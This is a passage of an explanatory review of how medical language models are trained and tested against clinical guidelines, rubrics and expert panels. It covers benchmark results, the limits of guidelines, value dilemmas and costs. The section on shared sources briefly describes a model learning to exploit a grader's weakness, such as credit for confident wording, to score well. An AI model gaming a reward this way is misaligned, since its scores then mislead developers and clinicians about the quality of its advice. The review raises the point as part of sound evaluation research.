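The physicians also worked fast. Lyu and colleagues report that 111 physicians worked 632 hours at $24 an hour, for a total of $15,173. That is about $2 and 5.4 minutes per question. Even if those hours cover only the revising and auditing, each physician had about two minutes to read a rubric and comment on it. A guideline panel would spend far longer on a disputed question, so the gain from revision may have been small partly because the physicians had so little time.

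Rubrics built from the principles did about as well as those physicians had revised by hand, which supports using agreed principles for behaviour that recurs across many questions. The result is less informative about disputed facts, which principles can't supply.

### Training on a guideline's text

A developer could also skip the rubrics and train a model on the guidelines themselves. Giuffrè, You and colleagues tried this for bleeding in the upper digestive tract in *Expert of Experts Verification and Alignment (EVAL) Framework for Large Language Models* (2025). Five senior guideline authors on the condition helped to write 13 questions, and each answered them independently. They did not meet to agree on a single answer, so the answers are individual expert opinions.

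Giuffrè and colleagues used the authors' answers as a reference for marking and fine-tuned models on the text of the US guidelines. They held back the European and Asia-Pacific guidelines to check the fine-tuning. They also tried giving models guideline text with each question. Two gastroenterologists, who did not know which model had produced each answer, compared the models' answers to the 13 questions with the guidelines and the authors' answers. The other two tests used 117 questions from trainee doctors in simulated cases and 40 multiple-choice questions from a professional society.

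| Version of GPT-4o | Authors' questions | Trainees' questions | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.2% | 71.8% | 72.5% |
| Fine-tuned on guidelines | 88.5% | 84.6% | 87.5% |
| Given guideline text to read | 87.7% | 82.1% | 82.5% |
| Both | 83.1% | 82.1% | 82.5% |

Fine-tuning helped, but supplying the guideline text worked about as well, and none of the differences between the two were statistically significant. Supplying the text may be the better choice for many questions, since a developer can replace an outdated guideline without retraining the model.

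Fine-tuning made some weaker models worse. Llama-2-7B's accuracy on the trainees' questions fell from 33.3% to 23.9%, while the much larger Llama-2-70B's rose from 38.5% to 72.6%. These models are old, but the results suggest that a model may need to be fairly capable before it can learn to answer questions from a guideline's text.

Giuffrè and colleagues also trained a reward model on expert-graded answers. They used it to select answers rather than to train a language model. The language model produced five answers to each question, and they kept the one the reward model scored highest. With the fine-tuned GPT-4o, this raised accuracy from 89.3% to 90.3% at the lower randomness settings, and from 65.0% to 79.6% at higher settings, where the model made more mistakes.

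The reward model was trained on answers to the authors' 13 questions, and this check tested it on new answers to the same questions. It may have learned what a good answer to each of those questions looks like without learning to recognise good advice in general. Giuffrè and colleagues acknowledge that it might not work as well on entirely different clinical questions.

### General criteria as rewards

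Case-by-case rubrics are expensive, so other researchers have looked for a short list of criteria that works for many questions. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) started from HealthBench's physician-written criteria for tasks that involve health data, such as summarising test results. They used software to group criteria with similar meanings, had experts correct the groups, and wrote one general criterion for each group, 29 in all. For example, "doesn't invent a lab result" and "keeps the patient's details accurate" became one criterion about staying faithful to the available information.

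For each question, a language model selects the criteria that apply. The reward is then

(good behaviours present − bad behaviours present) ÷ number of criteria selected.

Every criterion counts equally, so inventing a lab result lowers a model's score no more than a minor fault would. Yang and colleagues chose equal weighting for simplicity and acknowledge that it ignores how serious each error is.

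Training two Qwen models on the general criteria with this reward worked better than training on rubrics that GPT-4.1 had written for each question, or on broad instructions such as following the user's request. It worked almost as well as training on the physicians' original case-by-case criteria. The selection step mattered a great deal. The smaller model scored 0.345 on health data tasks with selection, but 0.051 when all 29 criteria applied to every question.

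Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) at Google built a larger set, RubricsTree, with more than 100 yes-or-no criteria for health assistants that use data from wearable devices. The panel that wrote the criteria reviewed about 4,000 real questions, but it was very different from a guideline panel because it had only one physician alongside eight health researchers and engineers.

Zhang and colleagues then used RubricsTree as the reward for training three small Qwen models. The training conversations came from the part of HealthBench that uses the 34 criteria on which physicians had strongly agreed. Test scores rose by 66.7% for the smallest model, 55.3% for the middle one and 40.3% for the largest. These are relative gains, which look large when the starting score is low. For example, a rise from 0.12 to 0.20 would be a 66.7% gain. Zhang and colleagues compare each model only with its own starting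 point, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the panel's criteria or whether another sensible rubric would have worked as well.

Training may not always be necessary. When Zhang and colleagues put their criteria in the prompt and let the model revise its answer once, scores on difficult HealthBench questions rose by between 18.6% and 66.4% across eight Gemini and GPT models. Supplying criteria in the prompt also improved answers in studies by Lyu and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues. A developer with newly agreed criteria could try this before paying for demonstrations or training.

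### When the target and the test share a source

If a developer trained a model on a PSA rubric taken from the UK NSC's papers and tested it with criteria from the same papers, the model could earn full marks for an answer that the American Cancer Society would consider wrong. The score would show that the training had worked without establishing that the advice was good.

Several of these studies have some version of this problem. Yang and colleagues derived their 29 criteria from HealthBench and did most of their testing on it. They argue that this isn't circular, because they graded the answers with the physicians' original criteria, not their own 29. But the 29 summarize criteria from the same group of physicians, so any blind spot in the originals would probably appear in both. Their results on CSEDB, a Chinese benchmark with separate criteria, are stronger evidence. There too, the general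 criteria did better than the other rewards they tried.

The study of digestive bleeding used the guidelines as both the training text and the grading standard, and the people who wrote the reference answers had also written guidelines. This design is reasonable if the aim is to make a model follow guidelines, but it can't reveal mistakes in them.

Lyu and colleagues' main experiment is more independent, because their physicians wrote criteria for questions from other sources and HealthBench's physicians had no part in it. Still, language models graded the answers in both training and testing. Qwen3-32B, which graded the training answers, matched the judgements of HealthBench's usual grader, GPT-4.1, 87.6% of the time. If the two graders share a weakness, such as giving credit for confident wording, a model could learn to exploit it and score well on the test.

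Having the same people write the criteria and check the scores can cause the same problem as shared documents. Zhang and colleagues report that scores from RubricsTree agreed well with those of six human experts (kappa 0.79), and describe this group as mostly separate from the panel that wrote the criteria. But the only physician among the six appears to be the one who led the writing of the criteria.

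### Individual experts or a panel?

None of these studies trained one copy of a model on individual experts' answers and another on a panel's answers to the same questions, so they can't show whether panel agreement produces better training answers.

Lyu and colleagues come closest, because they trained the same model on different versions of the same rubrics. But every version began with a vote by three physicians, and the revised version needed only two physicians to agree. The physicians didn't review the evidence together or hear from patients. Giuffrè and colleagues had separate answers from five guideline authors and could have asked them to agree on a joint answer, but used the separate answers only for marking and for ranking models.

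*Health-SCORE* compares individual physicians' criteria with a condensed version that experts had checked. The two worked about equally well as rewards. However, the experts checked whether similar criteria belonged together and didn't debate whether the criteria were medically correct.

Overall, these studies support training on detailed medical criteria. They give much weaker support to the idea in Mutisya and colleagues' roadmap that tying the criteria to guidelines improves training, because none of them compared rubrics that differed only in whether they were tied to a guideline.

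### Knowing a guideline and using it

Tests of existing models can show what a developer most needs to teach. Zhao and colleagues gave ten models the three kinds of question in their benchmark, Med Evidence Bench:

| Type of question | Number | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice about what a guideline recommends | 319 | 0.975–0.997 |
| Short case that states the clinical question | 852 | 0.292–0.658 |
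| Real laboratory report, with the problem not stated | 365 | 0.182–0.447 |

The weakest model answered 311 of the 319 guideline questions correctly. For the laboratory reports, the models had to identify what was wrong, find the relevant rule and apply it. On average, they earned 77% of the points for identifying the important information, 37% for applying evidence and 16% for recommending what to do next.

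Some of the drop comes from the test's format. A multiple-choice question includes the right answer among its options, while the cases require the model to write its own answer. The models also earned 17% of the points for matching a case to the evidence, partly because these criteria required them to name a source, usually a Chinese guideline. The prompts hadn't asked for a source, so a model could reach the right conclusion and still lose the points. This requirement doesn't explain the low score for recommendations, although a model that followed an equivalent international guideline may have lost points there too.

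Zhao and colleagues did not give doctors the test. On another Chinese benchmark, by Zheng and colleagues, physicians' written answers met only 34% of the criteria, so a score of 0.447 may not be poor by human standards.

Even so, the gap suggests that demonstrations that only restate a guideline would teach these models little. Demonstrations would probably be more useful if they showed how to get from unexplained results to the rule that applies, and then to advice for the patient. Doctors may need a panel for this step as well, because when three physicians graded one model's answers to the laboratory cases, they agreed least about whether it had applied the evidence correctly.

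### Where the evidence runs out

*GAPS* tested how well models perform as the evidence gets thinner. Its 92 questions were built around one American lung cancer guideline and the studies behind it, following citations back up to three steps. An AI agent wrote the rubrics by imitating the GRADE process. It put each question in PICO form and searched guidelines first, then systematic reviews, trials and observational studies. If it found too little, it broadened the question, for example by accepting evidence from a wider group of patients. It then rated the certainty of the evidence and turned its conclusions into rubric criteria.

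GPT-5, the best of the five models tested in 2025, scored 0.72 on factual questions and 0.68 on decisions that the guideline covers. It scored 0.45 when the evidence only partly supported a decision, such as how to manage small lung nodules during pregnancy. The other four models scored below 0.35 on those questions. Claude Opus 4 made a quarter of the critical errors listed in the rubrics for those questions, or about four of roughly 16. There were only seven such questions.

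The rubrics are also least reliable for these questions, because no human panel agreed on them and the agent had to use its own judgement about how far evidence from other patients applied. A model could lose points for reasoning badly or for reaching a different but defensible conclusion.

Models were also easy to mislead. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on decisions covered by the guideline fell from 0.62 to 0.33 when the question contained a false or misleading premise. A set of demonstrations should therefore include some questions that contain a mistake, with answers that politely correct it.

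In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, Wang and Chen (2025) used GPT-4o to write questions and most of the correct answers from 8,533 summaries of Cochrane reviews, 2,581 American Heart Association recommendations and 289 other guideline documents. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, correctly answered 94.0% of the American Heart Association questions, compared with 60.3% of those from Cochrane reviews and 56.3% of those from the other guidelines.

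The heart questions may have been easier. They asked whether evidence supports a recommendation, and for a published recommendation the answer will usually be "yes". GPT-4o-mini got about 155 answers wrong. Of these, 101 concerned recommendations based on limited data or expert opinion, and only 3 concerned recommendations with the best trial evidence. These counts partly depend on how many recommendations of each kind there were.

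GPT-5 did somewhat better on the Cochrane questions, with 67.8% right, but it did poorly when the evidence was insufficient. It answered "not enough evidence" on only 37% of the 1,054 questions where that was the right answer. When it gave that answer, it was right 30% of the time. It also did worse on obscure topics, with 59% accuracy on reviews with fewer than 10 citations, compared with 79% on those with more than 100.

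The answer key contains mistakes too. Wang and Chen checked 100 of the Cochrane questions by hand and found that 86 answers fully matched the source. So some of the models' apparent errors must be errors in the key, especially since "no effect" and "not enough evidence" are easy to confuse.

When Wang and Chen gave GPT-5 the summary of the right review for questions it had previously got wrong, it answered 79% of them correctly. With the three most relevant summaries from a search of PubMed, a database of medical research, it answered only 23% correctly. So the model could usually interpret the evidence once it had the right source, but an ordinary search often failed to find that source. A written record of sources, like the one in the PSA example, could help with this. Demonstrations could still teach the model to report when a search has found nothing useful.

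### Doctors applying the same guideline

Doctors who follow the same guideline can still reach different answers. In *CancerGUIDE*, Unell, Codella and colleagues (2025) recruited 13 cancer doctors to read the records of 121 patients with lung cancer and trace each patient's path through an American guideline. The guideline works like a flow chart, in which questions about the patient lead to a recommended treatment. The records averaged about 55,000 characters, and the doctors spent 46.5 minutes on each one.

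Two doctors independently traced 11 of the records. They reached the same final treatment in 7 (64%), and their paths overlapped by 69% on average. With so few records, the true rate of agreement on the final treatment could plausibly be from about 35% to 85%.

Unell and colleagues looked at why the doctors had disagreed about the other four patients. Two disputes were about whether the patient's past care had followed the guideline. In the third, the doctors had made assumptions about the patient's history, and they agreed once they relied strictly on the record. In the fourth, one doctor had got the stage of the cancer wrong. Resolving these disagreements required clearer instructions or a second doctor to catch the mistake, and a new evidence review would not have settled any of them.

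The best models matched the doctors' final treatment for only 36% of the patients, well below the doctors' agreement with each other, though the two figures come from different sets of records. A model's consistency helped predict its accuracy. Unell and colleagues ran each model ten times per patient and trained a simple classifier on how often the answers agreed within and between models. Given one correct and one incorrect recommendation, the classifier would rate the correct one higher about 80% of the time. A developer could use a similar classifier to decide which draft answers most need expert review.

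Unell and colleagues paid doctors $500 an hour, so a single reading of one record cost about $390. They put the total at more than 130 hours, or at least $65,000. Lyu and colleagues paid about $2 per question, but the task was much quicker and the hourly rate was a twentieth as high. The cost of a guideline-based answer depends heavily on whether the doctor is checking a short reply or working through a real patient's history. When doctors work through patient histories, a developer should budget for two doctors per record, even if everyone accepts the guideline.

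## When is guideline consensus the wrong target?

Guideline consensus is a poor target when the guideline is out of date or doesn't fit the person asking, and it can't settle a choice that depends on what that person values. Kaul and Khurshid argue that medical AI should learn more from patient outcomes and less from guidelines and doctors' opinions. They identify real gaps in guidelines, but patient records have serious faults too, and in their main example the AI also failed to follow the guideline.

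### The case for learning from outcomes

Doctors in the United States spend years in residency, where they see what happens to the patients they treat. Kaul and Khurshid reviewed recent medical models and found that the language models had learned from publications, guidelines, exam questions and often patients' notes and scans, but not from records that link a treatment to its result. Only some much smaller models, which process coded health records instead of language, had learned from such links.

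Tests of medical AI also rarely use real outcomes. A recent review covered 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models, 789 of them nominally about treatment. Kaul and Khurshid had a language model classify those 789 from their titles and abstracts. In 702 (89%), the standard for a right answer was a guideline or human opinion. Only 16 were reusable tests of treatment that used real outcomes.

They would train models on records that follow patients over time, such as a dataset of about 400,000 critical-care patients, and then test whether the models can predict the results of randomised trials. Eventually they want AI to help write guidelines as well as read them.

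Part of their objection is that a guideline sets a general professional standard. In US law, following one may protect a doctor from a malpractice claim, but departing from one is not malpractice in itself. A model that sticks to guidelines may therefore give answers that are easy to defend but not the best for the patient.

### The woman with swollen feet

The main example is an 87-year-old woman with heart failure, an irregular heartbeat and high blood pressure. She is unsteady on her feet and doesn't always take her medicines. One of them, diltiazem, slows the heart and lowers blood pressure, but it can also make the feet and ankles swell. She takes furosemide, a diuretic, for the swelling. Furosemide lowers potassium, so she takes potassium as well. This is a prescribing cascade, in which a doctor mistakes a drug's side effect for a new problem and prescribes another drug to treat it.

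A new scan shows that her heart now pumps out less than 40% of the blood in its main chamber with each beat (her ejection fraction). Kaul and Khurshid asked OpenEvidence what to do next and compared its answer with her doctor's plan:

| Drug | OpenEvidence | Her doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Diltiazem | Not mentioned | Stop it and use losartan |
| Furosemide, 40 mg a day | Raise to 80 mg or more | Reduce |
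| Metoprolol, twice a day | Use the long-acting form, for her heart | Use the long-acting form, which also means fewer tablets |
| Other new drugs | Add two and consider a third | None |

OpenEvidence described its plan as "guideline-directed". Two OpenAI products for health professionals also failed to identify the cascade, although one of them, ChatGPT for Clinicians, advised stopping diltiazem and warned against raising the diuretic aggressively. The woman's symptoms improved notably after her care team changed her medicines, according to the original case report, *Optimizing Medications in Patients with Cardiovascular Disease*, by Ha, Meyer and colleagues.

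However, OpenEvidence's answer didn't follow the guideline either. The 2022 US heart failure guideline recommends against diltiazem and similar drugs for anyone with an ejection fraction of 50% or less, as Ford, Dore and Bartlett (2023) explain in *Management of Heart Failure*. A model that applied this rule would have removed the likely cause of the swelling without identifying the cascade. According to anew health's *PACE Case*, pharmacists who advised on what seems to be the same patient used the US guideline to support changing metoprolol. In their account, the doctor replaced diltiazem with amlodipine, not losartan, and planned to adjust the furosemide later.

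We also can't tell from one patient's recovery which plan was better, because she received only one of them. The guideline supports the drugs that OpenEvidence suggested adding. Ford and colleagues report an estimate that the full combination reduces deaths by 73% compared with no treatment, though a frail woman who misses doses might benefit much less.

### Do doctors just repeat the guideline?

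Kaul and Khurshid suspect that doctors who write criteria for AI tests defer to guidelines and leave out much of what they know from experience. They cite HealthBench Professional, where they estimate that 86% of the clinical criteria match a guideline (89% before adjusting for matching errors). In large studies of ordinary care, doctors follow guidelines only about 55–60% of the time.

These figures measure different things. The 86% is the share of what doctors wrote that a guideline supports, while the 55–60% is roughly the share of guideline-recommended care that patients received. If a guideline recommends ten things and a doctor does five of them and nothing else, the doctor scores 100% on the first measure, because the guideline supports everything they did, but 50% on the second. Doctors could therefore produce both figures while behaving the same way on the test and in the clinic.

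The lower end of the range comes from McGlynn, Asch and colleagues (2003), in *The Quality of Health Care Delivered to Adults in the United States*. They checked the medical records of 6,712 adults against 439 indicators that RAND/UCLA panels had approved, and found that patients received 54.9% of recommended care. The rate was 68.6% for medication but only 18.3% for counselling, such as advising a smoker to quit. A doctor who skips that advice has probably run out of time or forgotten, rather than judged it wrong for the patient. Missing notes also lowered the scores, by as much as 10 points according to McGlynn and colleagues.

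Most of the shortfall was care that patients didn't get. On the indicators for overuse, 11.3% of patients received care that was not recommended and could have harmed them. Such overuse is closer to contradicting a guideline, and guidelines contradicted about 3% of the clinical criteria in HealthBench Professional. The gap between 11.3% and about 3% is much smaller than the one between 86% and 55%.

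*CareTrack* (Runciman, Hunt and colleagues, 2012), an Australian study, found that 57% of care was appropriate. In *A dog walking on its hind legs?*, Scott and Del Mar (2012) point out that 71% of CareTrack's indicators relied on consensus recommendations and that the indicators don't reflect care tailored to individual patients. This partly supports Kaul and Khurshid, because some of the care counted as inappropriate may have been good, though the study can't show how much.

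Better evidence comes from Sweden, where Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues studied 63 medication guidelines in *A Taste of Their Own Medicine* (2022). Doctors and their close relatives followed the guidelines 3.8 percentage points less often than similar patients, who followed them 54.4% of the time. The difference was larger where the clinical reason for the advice was weaker, so people with expert knowledge may be choosing which advice to ignore. But 3.8 points is small beside the gap that Kaul and Khurshid want to explain, and the experts' choices aren't necessarily better. The difference was largest for antibiotics, according to MDedge, and doctors may be giving their own families stronger drugs than they need.

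A fairer test would give doctors the same real cases and ask some to write criteria and others to say what they would do. Until someone runs that test, the 86% shows that doctors paid to write criteria mostly supply guideline content, but it doesn't show that they would treat the patient differently.

### Patient records can mislead too

Doctors don't choose treatments at random, so records can make a good drug look dangerous. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of death from 40% to 30% in severely ill patients and from 5% to 4% in mildly ill ones, and doctors mostly give it to the severely ill:

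| Deaths | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 240 of 800 | 80 of 200 |
| Mildly ill | 8 of 200 | 40 of 800 |
| All patients | 248 of 1,000 (24.8%) | 120 of 1,000 (12.0%) |

The drug helps both groups, but a model trained only on the totals would indicate that it doubles the risk of death. Statisticians call this confounding. Comparing patients who are equally ill solves the problem here only if the records show how ill each patient was.

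The 87-year-old's records might not show that she had a side effect. Patients often don't report side effects, and doctors often mistake the ones they do report for a new disease, according to a commentary summarised in NHS SPS's *Evaluation of a Common Prescribing Cascade of Calcium Channel Blockers and Diuretics*. A model that imitated thousands of such records could learn to prescribe furosemide to people on diltiazem, the mistake it is supposed to catch.

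Careful researchers can still detect a cascade in records. The same NHS page describes a Canadian study in which older adults who started a calcium channel blocker, the family of drugs that includes diltiazem, were more likely to receive a diuretic like furosemide within 90 days than those who started other blood pressure drugs. Rochon, Austin and colleagues, in *Association of a Calcium Channel Blocker and Diuretic Prescribing Cascade* (2023), studied the harm this cascade causes. They left out people with a history of heart failure, which makes sense because heart failure also causes swelling, so their results don't cover a patient like her.

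Kaul and Khurshid would use randomised trials for testing because randomisation avoids confounding. However, trials often exclude frail people with several diseases. Kaul and Khurshid reply that a trial's entry rules and other design features are known, so a model can learn how these affect the result and separate that from the treatment's effect. This could work where trials differ enough in these features to compare, but the model would still have to extrapolate for a patient unlike anyone enrolled in a trial.

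Kaul and Khurshid also answer some practical objections. On privacy, they say that developers already train on private patient data and can use techniques that limit what a model reveals about any one person. They concede that most record databases aren't ready for large-scale training, and recommend a gradual change that could take years.

The best practical argument for guidelines is that a doctor can check a training answer against a guideline passage in minutes. To check a model's prediction for one patient, the doctor would need to know what would have happened under a treatment the patient didn't receive. Kaul and Khurshid acknowledge that nobody can check most treatment plans directly, so we have to trust the method that produced them. This applies to their own proposal too, and a guideline panel at least publishes its search, its ratings and its reasons.

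Guidelines and patient outcomes also overlap as targets, since a GRADE review summarizes what happened to patients in trials. A developer could keep the guideline as the target and use patient records to find answers that need another look, such as those where people who got the recommended drug did unexpectedly badly.

### Old advice and reversed advice

The evidence behind a guideline can already be old when the guideline is published. The *2022 AHA/ACC/HFSA Guideline for the Management of Heart Failure* (2022) came out in May 2022, but its main literature search ran between May and December 2020. It replaced a guideline from 2013 and a partial update from 2017.

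Kaul and Khurshid illustrate the problem with a 37-year-old man whose doctor wanted to know how to manage his risk of heart disease. OpenEvidence recommended a statin, mostly because of his LDL cholesterol and a scan of his heart arteries, and cited a 2018 US guideline. Its answer left out his result for apolipoprotein B. Each of the particles that help to clog arteries carries one copy of this protein, so measuring it shows how many particles there are, while LDL cholesterol shows only how much cholesterol some of them carry. Many researchers now think the particle count predicts risk better. The guideline passage that OpenEvidence relied on also didn't strictly apply to him, because he was three years too young.

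Kaul and Khurshid don't claim that the statin was wrong. They note that a 2021 Canadian guideline already gave apolipoprotein B a main role, so a newer guideline would have fixed much of the problem. Expiry dates on training answers and faster updates would help here.

Reversed advice is harder to deal with because it was wrong from the start, so an expiry date wouldn't have helped. Kaul and Khurshid cite a 2013 analysis of 146 medical practices that later research contradicted. Matching the wording to the certainty of the evidence gives some protection, because readers who saw "may" at least had some warning.

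Conclusions from outcome data can also change. Kaul and Khurshid list PSA testing among the screening tests that proved less worthwhile than expected, citing the American trial's first results, published in 2009. Since then, Cochrane's reviewers have lost confidence in that trial, and the European trial has found a small but lasting benefit.

### Patients with several diseases

Panels usually write each guideline for one disease. A patient with four diseases may qualify for the drugs in four guidelines, and perhaps nobody has considered what happens when she takes them all. The American Heart Association's *Deprescribing in Patients With Cardiovascular Disease Experiencing Polypharmacy* (2026) acknowledges that guideline-directed treatment often increases the number of drugs a patient takes. OpenEvidence's plan would have taken the 87-year-old from five drugs to as many as eight.

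Kaul and Khurshid say that guidelines don't deal with prescribing cascades, because a cascade depends on the order in which doctors prescribed the drugs, and fixing it means revisiting an earlier prescription. Guidelines for single diseases may well miss cascades, but other professional advice covers them. Doherty, Lund and colleagues (2025) describe a commonly identified cascade in which a calcium channel blocker causes swelling and a doctor prescribes a diuretic to treat it. The American Academy of Family Physicians advises stopping the drug that seems to cause the problem if there is a suitable alternative. The Heart Association also wants doctors to reassess a patient's drugs when they suspect a cascade, and to decide with the patient which ones to stop.

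A panel couldn't write an answer for every combination of diseases. Ten common diseases make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, even before counting the drugs each patient takes. Agreed principles would work well here, such as "before adding a drug for a new symptom, check whether a current drug could be causing it". The developer could then add a few worked cases, including this patient's, to show how to apply the principle.

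### Guidelines from richer countries

Following a guideline can require equipment and money that a patient's health system doesn't have. In the US heart failure guideline, the choice of drugs depends largely on ejection fraction, which requires an ultrasound scan of the heart. Clinicians at a rural clinic without a scanner can't tell which recommendations apply. The guideline also describes SGLT2 inhibitors, a group of drugs, as offering "intermediate economic value" at $60,000–90,000 for each year of life in full health. The UK NSC's model for prostate screening uses a value of £20,000 for such a year, so a British committee might reject a drug at that cost per year.

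Recommendations can also be hard to apply in other countries. The US guideline recommends a particular pair of drugs for some patients who identify as African American. In an editor's note to the summary by Ford and colleagues, Michael Arnold points out that this recommendation has the top evidence rating even though the guideline criticises the only trial behind it, partly for its uncertain definition of race. A developer would struggle to say how the recommendation applies to a patient in Lagos or São Paulo.

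Writing separate answers for each country solves part of this if a local guideline exists. If not, a local panel could adapt a foreign guideline without repeating the whole evidence review. Answers for poorer countries still shouldn't leave out better treatment, because a patient may be able to travel or pay for a scan. They could state the best-supported option and what to do if it isn't available.

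### Questions that no guideline covers

Guidelines did not address about 7% of the clinical criteria in HealthBench Professional. When guidelines don't address something, a model may wrongly conclude that the answer is "no". Kaul and Khurshid show this risk with official drug labels, which some researchers use to generate and check test questions. A label covers only approved uses, while in some fields 30–80% of prescriptions are for other uses.

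Kaul and Khurshid's example comes from a case report about a 28-year-old woman who kept getting pancreatitis. She carried one altered copy of the gene involved in cystic fibrosis, and her pancreatitis cleared up when doctors gave her ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug. Kaul and Khurshid gave Gemini the drug's label and asked it to check the answer "ineffective", which it wrongly confirmed. When they added the case report, it chose "effective, with low certainty". It still answered "ineffective" for an invented patient whose pancreatitis came from alcohol, so it wasn't simply agreeing with the report.

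One recovery is very weak evidence, even with some genetic research behind it, and a strict reviewer might not accept calling the treatment "effective". But nobody knows enough to call it "ineffective" either. A panel could agree on something like "This has helped at least one similar patient, but nobody has tested it properly, so ask a specialist." Demonstrations like this would teach a model the difference between a treatment that failed in trials and one that nobody has tested in trials.

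### When doctors disagree about values

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, tested how models handle disputes about values. They used a language model to draft dilemmas, and physicians rejected 60 of the 110 drafts they reviewed. Each of the remaining 50 offers two medically reasonable options that favour different values. In one, a doctor has to decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital, which may prevent harm but overrides the patient's wishes.

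Twenty-five US physicians each chose between two options in 50 cases, and 12 models each answered every case ten times. In 24 of the cases, neither option got more than 70% of the physicians' votes. A typical model, however, gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases, and the models were no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians most.

On average, the models' answers mentioned 86% of the values at stake on both sides, counting each side equally, before recommending an option. When Chandak and colleagues removed the instruction to choose, about 99% of answers still recommended one.

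This doesn't show that models are more rigid than doctors, because the physicians' figures measure differences among 25 people, not how much one physician's answers would vary if asked the same question ten times, as each model was. The models also differed from each other about as much as the physicians did. But a patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can see another doctor, while a popular chatbot may give millions of people advice based on the same priorities.

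Chandak and colleagues also estimated how much weight each model gives to four values: the patient's autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and fairness. They labelled each option as promoting a value (+1), violating it (−1) or neither (0), and fitted

log(p / (1 − p)) = sum over the four values of weight × (label for option 1 − label for option 2),

where p is the share of answers that chose option 1. They then converted the weights into shares of 100%. Autonomy got 43.7% for the physicians as a group, but only 6.1–12.8% for four of the models, including GPT 5.2 and Grok 4. The other eight were within the range of individual physicians.

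The exact shares are uncertain because they depend on the labels. When other physicians relabelled the cases, only 6 of the 12 models kept the same top value, but GPT 5.2 and Grok 4 remained among the furthest from the physicians. The physicians were volunteers, mostly from academic hospitals, and developers have since replaced several of the models.

A model's priorities can also depend on the role it is given. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) describes how GPT-4, an older model, recommended growth hormone for a short boy when told to answer as a specialist, and justified refusing it when told to answer as an insurer.

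### Should a panel decide?

A panel shouldn't decide questions like whether a man should have a PSA test. He lives with the result, he can understand the trade-off, and either choice is reasonable. The panel can settle the facts and require the answer to present the choice to him. If he then asks for a recommendation, the model can base it on what he has said matters to him.

That rule doesn't cover every dilemma. The psychiatric patient has already refused to stay, and the doctor must decide whether to accept the refusal. In other cases the patient is unconscious, or the choice affects other people, as when two patients need the same organ. These cases need a default, and one set by a panel that publishes its reasons is better than whatever priorities a model picked up in training. Doctors have no special authority on how to rank fairness against freedom, so the panel would need patients,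 members of the public and people who know the law. It should also record the minority's view, because another country might reasonably adopt it.

When the choice belongs to the patient, a rubric criterion such as "discusses both options" would change little, because the models in this study mostly did that already and still recommended one. The criterion should require the model to ask what matters to the patient before recommending anything, and the demonstrations should show it doing so.

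## Can the process be made fast and cheap enough for model training?

A developer could afford to have a panel agree on answers to a few hundred important questions, but not to run a full guideline process for every training answer. Language models can already do much of the evidence work in hours instead of weeks. They are a poor substitute for the panel, though, because they often give the same answer to questions that still divide experts.

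### The price of a guideline

A guideline typically takes 18–30 months, and a major national one can cost up to about A$3 million, according to *Project planning*, a guide from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC). The council estimated the cost at about A$1 million until February 2026, when it raised the figure after feedback from guideline developers. An older article, *When is good, good enough?*, puts the direct costs of a US guideline at up to $200,000, which presumably excludes panel members' unpaid time.

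Australia's stroke guideline has more than 300 recommendations. If a guideline of that size cost A$3 million, each recommendation would cost about A$10,000. At that price per answer, a training set as large as MedInstruct-52k would cost over A$500 million.

*GUIDE* reports how long a human team took to update one British recommendation, on whether cataract patients should get lenses that let them see both near and far. Before the committee of eight met, two specialists and an analyst spent 138 hours on the evidence: 33 screening titles and abstracts, 21 reading full articles, 76 extracting and combining the data, and 8 rating the evidence. The committee took three days to agree on a draft, and the whole update took 23 days.

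### What would one answer cost?

At 46.5 minutes per record and $500 an hour, reading all 121 records once in the lung cancer study by Unell and colleagues would cost about $47,000. That excludes any second readings or meetings to settle disagreements.

The estimates below use the same time and hourly rate for an answer by one expert. For a panel, they include an hour on the question for each of nine members, an hour for a writer to write the answer, and half an hour for a checker. They use 138 hours for a new evidence review, as in the cataract update. They price everyone's time at $500 an hour, which is probably too much for analysts and lay members, and leave out organisers and software.

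| Method | Paid hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One expert writes the answer | 0.8 | $390 |
| A panel agrees on the content, using an existing guideline | 10.5 | $5,250 |
| A panel agrees on the content after a new evidence review | 148.5 | $74,000 |

If the nine members took three days, as the cataract committee did, and worked eight hours a day, the last figure would rise to about $178,000.

Using the panel's work for several answers lowers the price of each. Suppose writers turn one content sheet into ten answers for people of different ages and risks. The developer pays the panel $4,500 once, then pays $750 to have each answer written and checked. Each answer therefore costs $1,200, about three times the price of an answer from one expert.

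Suppose a developer wants 10,000 demonstrations. Single experts could write them all for $3.9 million. Alternatively, 200 questions could go to a panel, with writers producing ten answers to each. Those 2,000 answers would cost $2.4 million, and single experts could write the other 8,000 for $3.1 million, bringing the total to $5.5 million, or about 40% more. A new evidence review for each of the 200 questions would add $13.8 million, so the reviews are the first place to look for savings.

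### Reusing what others have agreed

The cheapest option is to reuse an existing review. *Using the GRADE‐ADOLOPMENT framework in developing the Philippine national screening guideline recommendations* describes how a team produced 23 recommendations on screening for 16 conditions in six months. The team relied mainly on guidelines from the United States, Canada and the World Health Organization that had top marks for rigour, and added local evidence on cost, feasibility and how common each disease was. For 13 topics, the team's advice was similar to the original.

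Reuse works only if a current guideline exists. *Time for an Update* (White, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) found 31 national guidelines for the conditions that affect Australians most. On average, the guidelines were 8.6 years old and their last evidence searches 9.8. Fewer than half used GRADE. A developer writing answers for Australians would often have to start from a newer foreign guideline, as the Philippine team did.

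Agreed principles cost even less per question. If a panel spent nine hours on each of 119 principles, the number Lyu and colleagues used, the work would cost about $536,000, or $54 per question if the principles covered 10,000 questions. The developer would still need reviews and panels for disputed facts.

### Keeping answers up to date

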